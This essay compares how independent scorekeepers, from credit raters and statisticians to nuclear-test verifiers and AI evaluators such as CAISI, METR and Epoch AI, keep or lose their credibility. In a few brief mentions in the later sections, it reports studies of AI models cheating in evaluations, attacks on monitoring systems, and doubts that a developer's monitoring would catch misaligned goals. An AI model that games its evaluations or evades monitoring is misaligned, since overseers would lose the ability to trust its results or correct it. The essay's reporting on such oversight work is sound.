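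Payment can't be the whole explanation, because companies also pay for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings held up fairly well. One difference is that a handful of big banks brought most of the mortgage business, so losing one meant losing a lot of income. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a formal model to show that an agency's concern for its reputation keeps it honest only if enough of its income comes from simpler products. The agencies' models also badly underestimated a nationwide fall in house prices, a mistake that agencies paid by investors might have made too.

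Regulators made the problem worse by writing ratings into the law. A triple-A grade reduced the capital a bank had to hold, and ratings determined what some funds could buy, so many buyers needed the grade whether or not they believed it. Budget rules create similar demand for CBO's scores, but a bill's sponsor can't choose among several budget offices to get the lowest cost estimate.

Interested parties controlled the credit rating agencies' funding, and a fairly simple fix was available. In 2010 the Senate voted for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board assign an agency to each new security. The banks selling the securities would still have paid for the ratings but could no longer have chosen the agency. The final law replaced this with a study, and regulators never adopted the idea. AI developers are in a similar position to the banks because they mostly decide which outside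 groups test their models before release.

S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017 to settle government lawsuits over their ratings, but both still dominate the credit rating business.

### Prosecuting Greece's statistician

In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's budget deficit would exceed 12% of national output, about twice what its predecessor had forecast. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, had already refused several times to vouch for Greek figures. Greece set up an independent statistics office, and in August 2010 Andreas Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the International Monetary Fund, became its president.

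In November 2010 Georgiou's office put the 2009 deficit at 15.4%, partly because EU accounting rules required it to count the debts and losses of several state-owned companies. Eurostat accepted the figure without reservations, as it did every deficit figure Greece sent during Georgiou's five years in the post. Later revisions have kept the 2009 deficit above 15%.

Politicians and former colleagues accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify the spending cuts that Greece's lenders demanded. Prosecutors charged him with causing damage to the state, which carried a possible life sentence. His accusers put the damage at €171 billion. The dates alone make the accusation weak, because Greece had signed its first bailout in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took the job. Greek courts dismissed the main charge more than once, and higher courts revived it, before the case ended in 2019.

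Two smaller cases went against Georgiou. In 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for sending the 2009 figure to Eurostat without a vote by his office's board, although the EU's code of practice for statistics makes the head of a statistics office solely responsible for such decisions. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that the proceedings had been unfair, because Greece's supreme court had not explained why it refused to consult the EU's own court about the case. Georgiou also lost a slander case over a public statement in which he defended his figures and criticised earlier ones. The offence, "simple slander", can cover true statements.

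The Greek office had more of the seven features than any of the other four bodies. EU law fixed its methods and publication dates, and Eurostat checked its work. But those features protect a leader from dismissal, and Georgiou's enemies used the courts. Legal immunity for official work done in good faith would have helped. So would a statute that plainly named the person who decides whether to publish, because confusion about the board's role was the basis of the only criminal conviction that was upheld. Even with both changes, a determined prosecutor might have found something else to charge him with.

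The statistics themselves came out of this well, but the next candidate for the job will have noticed what happened to Georgiou.

### What the survivors have in common

The table compares the five cases with CBO.

| Body | Protections it had | What gave way | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Balanced board, legal access to agencies' information | Yearly funding | A statute without a budget |
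| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Public methods, scheduled releases, published revisions | The commissioner's job | The figures, with gaps |
| *Doing Business* | Public scoring method | The data | A successor with no overall ranking |
| Credit rating agencies | Long public record of defaults | The accuracy of the ratings | The companies |
| Greek statistics office | EU accounting rules, checks by Eurostat | Its president's legal safety | The deficit figure |
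| CBO | Legal access to data, published errors | Nothing so far | The office |

CBO's formal protections are not much stronger than those of the bodies that failed. Congress sets its budget every year, and either chamber can remove its director. The Office of Technology Assessment arguably had a better formal safeguard, a board on which neither party had a majority.

The clearest difference is that other people routinely depend on CBO's next score. Congress needs scores to apply its own rules, and the majority party knows it will want them when it is in the minority. The labour bureau has this kind of protection too, because the Federal Reserve uses its figures to set interest rates and Social Security payments rise with its price index. Those users had a lot to lose from a commissioner who might suspend the jobs report.

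But the rating agencies were also indispensable, and that helped corrupt them, because the people who needed a rating could choose which agency supplied it. A scorekeeper is in the strongest position when many people must use its number and none of them can get one elsewhere.

It also helps if the head of the organisation cannot change the figures. Trump's firing of McEntarfer did not change the job numbers, whereas pressure from the top of the World Bank reached the people who entered the data.

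### Are these cases typical?

I chose these five cases because they failed, so they can't show how often scorekeepers fail.

The United States has 13 principal statistical agencies, and the American Statistical Association's comparison covers four forced removals of their heads from 2005 to 2025, including McEntarfer's. Over 273 agency-years, that gives a rough rate of 1.5% a year. At that rate, an agency would have about a 14% chance of having its head forced out in any ten years. The true rate may be higher, because the association was not trying to list every case. The long-run average may also be a poor guide to the next ten years, because two of the four removals happened in 2025.

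Closures seem to be rarer. Congress closed one of its four expert support agencies in 1995 and has closed none since. Most of the nearly 40 fiscal councils that existed at the end of 2016 have kept working, although Hungary's government had already stripped its council of its staff and most of its money after the council criticised the 2011 budget.

One closure is still enough to show that a balanced board doesn't guarantee survival. But the failures can't show that yearly funding leads to closure, because CBO and GAO also depend on yearly funding and remain open.

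These five cases probably leave out some failures. All five became public because somebody was fired, sued, investigated or shut down. A scorekeeper can fail much less visibly, by avoiding a subject that would cause trouble or by publishing less, as CAISI did when its public reports stopped. Such failures are hard to find because nobody keeps a list of the reports that agencies decided not to write.

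## Keeping score between rival states

Most of the scorekeepers discussed answered to one government, or to governments that could sit on the same board. Hostile states have no common legislature or court to fund a scorekeeper, protect its staff or make its findings count. The United States and China would be in that position over AI. Disputes over weapons provide the best evidence on whether rivals can trust one source and whether that source can survive their politics.

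### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite two months later. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many ICBMs it was deploying. In 1958 they thought it could have 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor.

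The agencies had little information. Gresham, a military historian, calls the CIA's efforts until the late 1950s shots in the dark, and says the views of the armed services' intelligence offices often prevailed over the CIA's. U-2 spy plane flights helped somewhat from 1956. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from Corona, a secret satellite that photographed Soviet territory.

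*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the US intelligence agencies' joint estimate of September 1961, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. It replaced an estimate made three months earlier. The true number was probably below ten.

The new evidence lowered some estimates, but the agencies kept their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, and said they were now more confident in it. For ICBMs, they explained that they had good coverage of just over half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put them, and that the upper figure of their range allowed for a few sites they had not found.

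The Air Force's intelligence chief still dissented, estimating about 50 launchers. The Air Force ran America's long-range missiles and bombers, so a large Soviet force helped its case for more of them. But even its estimate was far below the hundreds people had feared.

Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also described the difficulties of the missile programme. Unlike photographs, his reports depended on his loyalty, and according to the history site Weapons and Warfare, they did not immediately change the estimates because the Americans were still unsure of him.

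This dispute was between Americans, since Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had and boasted anyway. The satellite did not need their cooperation. The public could not see the photographs and learned the result from a speech by the deputy defence secretary in October 1961. A new sensor can therefore settle a question for the government that owns it, while everyone else still has to take that government's word.

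### How big were the Soviet tests?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate did not ratify it, but both governments said they would keep to it. By the 1980s the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviet Union of a "likely violation".

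The Americans measured Soviet tests from thousands of kilometres away by the seismic waves they sent through the Earth. From these waves seismologists calculate a magnitude, written mb:

mb = log(A/T) + B

Here A is the height of the wave in nanometres, T is the time one wave takes in seconds, and B corrects for distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so one extra unit of magnitude means waves ten times as large. A second equation links the magnitude to the yield Y, the energy of the explosion in kilotons:

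mb = a + b log Y

The number b measures how fast the magnitude rises with yield, and a depends largely on how well the rock carries the waves. Both have to be estimated from explosions of known yield. The Americans had those mainly from their own test site in Nevada, where hot and perhaps partly molten rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on cold, old rock that transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produced larger waves there, so using the Nevada value of a would overstate its yield.

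In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) related yield (Y) to seismic magnitude (mb) for large explosions in Nevada as log Y = 1.25mb − 4.95, or equivalently mb = 3.96 + 0.8 log Y. They estimated the difference between the US and Soviet test sites at 0.45 magnitude units. The US government's first official correction, in 1977, was only 0.2, though it later raised the figure.

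Take the Soviet test of November 2, 1972, with a magnitude of 6.16:

- Nevada formula, no correction: log Y = 1.25 × 6.16 − 4.95 = 2.75, so Y ≈ 562 kilotons
- Correction of 0.45: log Y = 1.25 × 5.71 − 4.95 = 2.19, so Y ≈ 154 kilotons

Soviet scientists published the yields of this and other old tests in 1989. They put this one at 165 kilotons, which was legal because the test came before the treaty. Ringdal (1989), in *NORSAR P-wave detection and yield estimation of selected Semipalatinsk explosions*, listed four of these tests with their magnitudes, so the same calculation can be done for each.

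| Test | Magnitude | Nevada formula | Corrected by 0.2 | Corrected by 0.45 | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 1969 | 6.02 | 376 | 211 | 103 | 125 |
| April 25, 1971 | 5.94 | 299 | 168 | 82 | 90 |
| November 2, 1972 | 6.16 | 562 | 316 | 154 | 165 |
| December 10, 1972 | 5.96 | 316 | 178 | 87 | 140 |

(Yields are in kilotons.)

The 1977 correction made all four tests look much too big, and Evernden and Marsh's made them look somewhat too small. On average, a correction of about 0.38 fits the Soviet figures best. If that is right, the 1977 correction would have made a test at exactly the legal limit look like about 250 kilotons.

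Four tests is a small sample, and the yields come from an interested party. But Ringdal also measured the tests with a different kind of seismic wave, which travels through the Earth's crust and avoids most of the problems caused by deep rock. Those measurements matched the relative sizes of the Soviet yields very closely.

The error was hard to correct from a distance. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) report in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River Test Site* that, until the Soviet figures came out, the open literature had discussed the yield of only one explosion at the main part of the site. They took its yield to be 111 kilotons, partly from the size of the crater.

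More measurements of the same kind would not have helped. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explained that a single method might be accurate to within a factor of 2, so a reading of 150 kilotons could mean a true yield anywhere from 75 to 300. Averaging three independent methods would reduce the factor to about 1.5. Averaging reduces random errors because they partly cancel out, but it doesn't correct an error that pushes every reading the same way, as the wrong rock did.

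The office found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the limit. When analysts used the same methods on American tests, about as many had estimates above it. A country that tests right at a limit should expect half its tests to have estimates slightly over it.

Even the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, told the Senate in February 1987 that its statistics were consistent with Soviet compliance. The president's report the following month repeated the charge of a likely violation.

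### Measuring at each other's test sites

The Office of Technology Assessment thought that calibrating the test sites would reduce the uncertainty more than anything else. This meant measuring a Soviet explosion on the spot, by a method that did not depend on distant rock, and comparing the result with the seismic reading.

American officials preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole next to the bomb, and the shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up. From the speed at which the cable shortens and the properties of the rock, they can estimate the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. The drawback was that foreign engineers had to work at the test site.

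The American and Soviet governments agreed to measure each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk a month later. Both sides measured the yields from close to the bombs. Seismic stations farther away also recorded the explosions, so their readings could be matched to those yields.

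New rules for checking the treaty followed in 1990, including on-site measurement of the larger tests. The Senate then approved the treaty 98 to 0, sixteen years after it was signed.

Seismologists probably learned less from the experiment than politicians did. Most of the scientific evidence for a larger correction was years old by 1988, and the government had already raised its correction more than once. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the renegotiation, say it changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance. They also argue that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented the uncertainty in order to keep testing nuclear weapons. If so, some of the doubt was not about seismology. The experiment still made that doubt harder to defend, because the measurements came from the method the administration had asked for.

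The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, had earlier agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The Soviets set off chemical explosions of known size for the project, and a station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded one of 10 tons.

### A tremor near Lop Nur

In February 2026 the United States made a similar accusation against China. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference that China had held a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and muffled it to hide it. China called the claim groundless and said Washington wanted an excuse to resume its own tests. President Trump had said the previous October that America would test "on an equal basis" with other countries (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

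This time there was a scorekeeper, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. It runs more than 300 monitoring facilities around the world that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. All member governments, including China and the United States, can see its data.

On February 6, CTBTO head Robert Floyd said the organization's monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Eleven days later, he added that the system had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The system can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that, so the data could not show what caused them.

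The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the February 6 statement could easily have thought it cleared China. The first statement should have included the detection limit, because finding nothing means little unless people know how large a test could have gone unnoticed.

Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, put the magnitude at 2.75. The Nevada formula, with the correction of 0.45 for Kazakh rock, converts that to a yield of roughly 8 tons. A bomb set off in a large underground cavity sends out weaker waves, and DiNanno alleged this kind of muffling. It can reduce the apparent yield 20 to 40 times in hard rock and up to 70 times in salt, according to a 2012 National Academies report that Liang cites. An apparent yield of 8 tons could therefore come from a muffled test of 170 to 340 tons in hard rock.

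The formula provides only a rough check, because it describes large explosions and the rock at China's Lop Nur test site may differ from Kazakhstan's. The check shows that the American claim is possible, but a small earthquake could have the same magnitude.

Other outsiders did not get much further:

- NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation whose instruments had recorded the Soviet tests, found a signal that could fit an explosion. It added that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the claim.
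- CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way in the images.
- JIIA, a Japanese research institute, noted that the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events lie more than 100 kilometres from the test site, although estimates of where such small events happened can be well off.

The treaty provides for on-site inspections, which might have settled the matter soon after the event. But inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, which requires nine more countries to ratify it. Those countries include China and the United States, which accuse each other of bad faith.

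The dispute continued through the autumn. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, reported quiet talks between the two governments about China's arsenal and its compliance with the ban. On September 30 the United States set off a large underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the explosion to the charge against China. The experiment should help, but how well its results apply at Lop Nur depends on the rock there, and the same problem arose at Semipalatinsk.

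### Iraq in 2003

After the Security Council passed a resolution in November 2002, weapons inspectors in Iraq could go anywhere in the country without notice, a power the CTBTO lacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear work. A separate UN commission under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

On March 7, 2003, ElBaradei told the Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said documents supposedly showing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

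Blix was more guarded. His inspectors had found no stockpiles, but they could not account for everything Iraq had once made. For example, an Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. The missing bombs might still exist, or the records might be wrong. Blix asked for more months to investigate.

Four days before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and pointed out that the agency had underestimated Iraq in the past. It had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

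The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for more than a year. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical stockpile at about the same time. The searchers found only some old, abandoned munitions.

ElBaradei was right, and Blix was right not to treat missing paperwork as proof of hidden weapons, but neither stopped the war. Their findings did carry weight with other governments. France, Germany and Russia cited them in arguing for more inspections, and the United States and Britain gave up trying to win a second resolution authorising force. But no rule required Washington to wait for the inspectors, and its leaders had reasons for war that their findings did not remove.

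The case also shows that it is much harder to prove something is absent than to prove it is present. Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in secret and could not produce full records. A government accused of hiding AI chips could face the same problem, because inspecting every data centre it declares would not rule out an undeclared one.

### Approving climate science line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a scorekeeper that about 195 member governments, including rivals, run jointly. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988. Mostly unpaid scientists review published research and write long reports. Government delegates then go through each report's summary for policymakers line by line, and nothing stays in unless they all accept it. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report.

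Oil exporters, island states, China and the United States have all approved the same sentences this way. A government cannot easily dismiss a finding as foreign propaganda after its own delegates accepted the wording. But any government can also delay a passage it finds awkward. In 2014 delegates removed from the summary charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, partly because the groupings might affect later negotiations over who had to cut emissions. The charts stayed in the full report, which delegates do not edit.

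Approval by governments does not catch every scientific mistake. The panel's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. That date was far too early. It came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a magazine article. When an Indian government paper disputed the alarm about the glaciers, the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, called the paper "voodoo science". The panel admitted the error in January 2010.

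Pachauri and the UN secretary-general then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In its report that August, the council judged the process successful overall but found that authors had not properly dealt with reviewers' comments on the glacier claim. It called for stronger editors, clearer labelling of sources that had not been through scientific review, and a policy on conflicts of interest. The panel adopted many of the changes. The error, in a volume of nearly a thousand pages, had done the panel more harm because its chairman had first attacked the critics.

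The harder test for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was political. American delegates under both Republican and Democratic presidents had approved its summaries, including the 2007 summary that attributed most of the recent warming to human activity. In early 2025 the Trump administration kept federal scientists away from a planning meeting in China. In January 2026 the president ordered the United States to leave the panel, along with 65 other international bodies.

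The panel continues without the United States, its most powerful member. But one administration's approval did not bind the next, and support for international science panels on AI could also end when governments change.

### What a similar exchange would need for AI

Counting AI chips is a fairly close parallel to the Joint Verification Experiment. Analysts who work from satellite images have to assume which chips are inside a Chinese data centre. A single visit to count the chips and meter the electricity at one site would show how far off such estimates are. Chinese analysts could do the same at an American site. Each side could then check its estimates of other sites against a known case.

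Tests of AI models could use the same approach. American and Chinese testers could each run their private benchmarks on the same open-weight models, half of them American and half Chinese, and publish all the scores. If each side's tests favoured its own country's models, the gap between the two sets of scores would give some measure of the bias.

Checking whether rival states follow rules on chip use would take more than one inspection. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that governments could combine. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use outside equipment, such as sensors that record how much power the chips draw and devices that intercept data passing between chips. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could be enough on its own, so the system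 could still work if one failed.

Both governments would have to vet the outside devices. They would also need small computing centres that both could physically secure, where they could analyse the results without exposing the models. Much of this does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. The checks that rely on people could start soonest, but a government determined to cheat could choose loyal staff and threaten the rest.

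Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle than it was in 1988. A cable beside a bomb could measure the yield without revealing how the bomb worked, but an inspector with access to the chips that run a model might be able to copy the model. A rival would value that copy more than any finding about compliance.

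## Who keeps score on AI now

No government lets a rival inspect its best AI models. But several organisations already test models with the developers' consent, or publish figures about AI that people on different sides quote. None of them has a legal right to see a company's models or records, and those with the closest access usually need permission to publish what they find.

### The US testing unit

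CAISI, which put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. ExecutiveGov describes CAISI as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. CAISI also evaluates foreign models, and President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. No statute lists these duties, so an administration can drop one without asking Congress.

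CAISI's budget is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives a figure of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British equivalent receives. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million this year, including half of a two-year loan, and the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. IFP thinks CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do what the Action Plan asks of it on AI readiness, slightly more than the Congressional Budget Office requested for its own 2027 budget.

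CAISI has unusually good access to developers' models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says the new agreements allow tests before release, and that developers may hand over models with reduced safeguards or none. For its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer layer of safeguards that ordinary customers get, which an outside tester with a paid account could not have done. But the agreements are voluntary, and later in May the Commerce Department removed the description of them from its website without explanation.

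CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting director since then. In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

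### What the June order stopped

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order, and CAISI would keep testing models internally.

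The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. After the order, CAISI published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, according to NIST's list of the unit's publications. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on July 17, about five and a half weeks after the Journal's story. The list also includes a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, open for comment until February 2027.

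Two kinds of finding are missing, one of which is censorship. CAISI measured it when it evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but not censorship, and the Kimi K3 report covers only hacking. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained that these results had stopped although the Action Plan asks for them. Nobody has shown that the June order was the cause, and the Kimi K3 testers said that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

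The other missing kind is a separate report on an American model. The most recent one on NIST's list is a joint test with the British institute from late 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. So the June order probably cut off reports that the public had hardly been getting. This matters more now because CAISI has agreements with five leading American developers and tests their models before release.

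CAISI's reports still include results for American models, but for comparison with Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, lists Mythos Preview's scores beside those of the Chinese model. Nothing in the published record suggests that these scores are wrong. But readers who rely on CAISI's reports will see American models only in comparisons that those models mostly win, and will not learn what worried the testers about them.

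The government has a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a report that explains how well an unreleased model breaks into computers could help attackers. The executive order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and lets the head of the NSA decide when to share results with developers and researchers. The argument for secrecy is stronger for technical details than for the rules of the process, which the administration has also withheld. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the group Protect Democracy sued over the secrecy. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses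 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Timing also affected the Fable 5 dispute. The Journal published its story on the day Anthropic released the model. CAISI seems to have tested the model shortly before Anthropic switched it off, and Transformer found that those tests had little influence on the decision. When the controls ended, the public learned of CAISI's favourable view of the new safeguards only through Anthropic.

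### Senator Budd's letter and the move to the White House

The first prominent objection to the order came from the president's own party. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and identified security flaws in DeepSeek's. OpenAI had asked for a stronger CAISI a week before the halt.

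The administration has instead moved the unit closer to the officials Budd was writing to. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials will answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the pair in about April to help manage the unit. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

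A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the unit's leaders should be closer to decisions about AI. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable dispute gives this argument some support, since CAISI had the technical staff and the test results but others made the decision.

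Britain's experience supports this too. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer thinks the institute has more influence across the British government than CAISI has in Washington.

But an adviser can change a president's mind with a number that nobody else sees, while a scorekeeper can settle a public argument only if its critics see the number. One of the two officials who will now supervise CAISI's staff helped stop its reports. The Congressional Budget Office is also close to the politicians it serves, but it publishes its estimates even when they embarrass the majority.

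### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and publishes a lot more. In one week of July 2026, UK AISI posted the joint assessment of Kimi K3, a study of models cheating in its own evaluations, and early lessons from attacking the systems that AI companies use to monitor their models. It also publishes Inspect, the software it uses to write its tests. CAISI used Inspect for parts of its GLM-5.2 assessment, which makes the two institutes' results easier to compare, though a flaw in a shared test would affect both.

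The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on companies wanting its help. Many do. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British testers found, and none that CAISI found. Companies that want to fix flaws have good reason to invite a skilled tester, but less reason to invite one whose report might stop a sale. The public can therefore learn little from a voluntary arrangement about how the institute would fare in a serious dispute.

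The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment and signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Ministers can also change what the institute studies. When they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers do not appear to have stopped it from publishing a finding, but British law would not prevent them from doing so.

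### METR

METR, the testing group behind the time-horizon estimates, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now heads AI safety at CAISI. Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, both used to work at OpenAI. The field is small, and the people who know how to test the best models have often worked for the companies that make them.

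Donations pay for most of METR's work. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. It does not take fees from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models and free computing credits.

Access gives the companies more influence than money does. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let it see some of the model's private reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this in the report, so readers know that OpenAI could have removed something, but not whether it did.

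METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from October 2026, shows what this kind of access can produce. Anthropic had said that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm. It gave little credit to the company's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

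METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check that judgement because they can't see the examples.

There are still good reasons to take the review seriously. METR criticised Anthropic even though it depends on the company for access. It also agreed that the risk was low, which sceptics would not expect from an organisation founded out of worry about dangerous AI.

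### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI, the research group behind many of the estimates of chips and capability gaps, works mostly from public information. It therefore needs much less permission than METR. It publishes its data, explains its methods and admits its mistakes, as it did over Oracle's chips. Its largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. (The same foundation is the main funder of Transformer, which reported on CAISI's troubles.)

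Epoch AI also does paid work for AI companies, and one of these contracts damaged its reputation. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems commissioned from mathematicians and kept private so that models could not train on them. The best models solved about 2%. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

On the same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and owned its 300 core problems. It also had the solutions to most of them, though Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known any of this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3, and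 that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for openness. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, compared with 25% in OpenAI's test. But OpenAI had tested an earlier version that used more computing power, and Epoch AI changed the set of problems between the two tests.

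Keeping a test's questions private prevents cheating only by people who don't have them. If one competitor has the questions, the others have to trust it not to cheat, and in this case they didn't know they were doing so. Epoch AI could have avoided most of the damage by naming its client in the first announcement. A scorekeeper that accepts companies' money needs a rule against signing any contract it can't disclose.

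### Companies that rank models

Artificial Analysis is a private company that runs a set of public benchmarks on each new model and combines them into an "Intelligence Index". It does the testing itself and explains its methods on its website. It earns money from subscribers and from private tests for companies, including some whose models it ranks. It says nobody can pay to change a public result. Its early backers included a start-up programme run by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both went to work on AI at Meta in 2025. Others can rerun many of its tests, and these ties don't show that the index is biased, but someone who lost a policy argument because of the index could cite them as reasons to distrust it.

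Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores on the same chess-style scale that CAISI uses, so a model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time.

Students at the University of California, Berkeley, started the project in 2023. It became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz, which also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI. It now sells evaluation services to AI developers.

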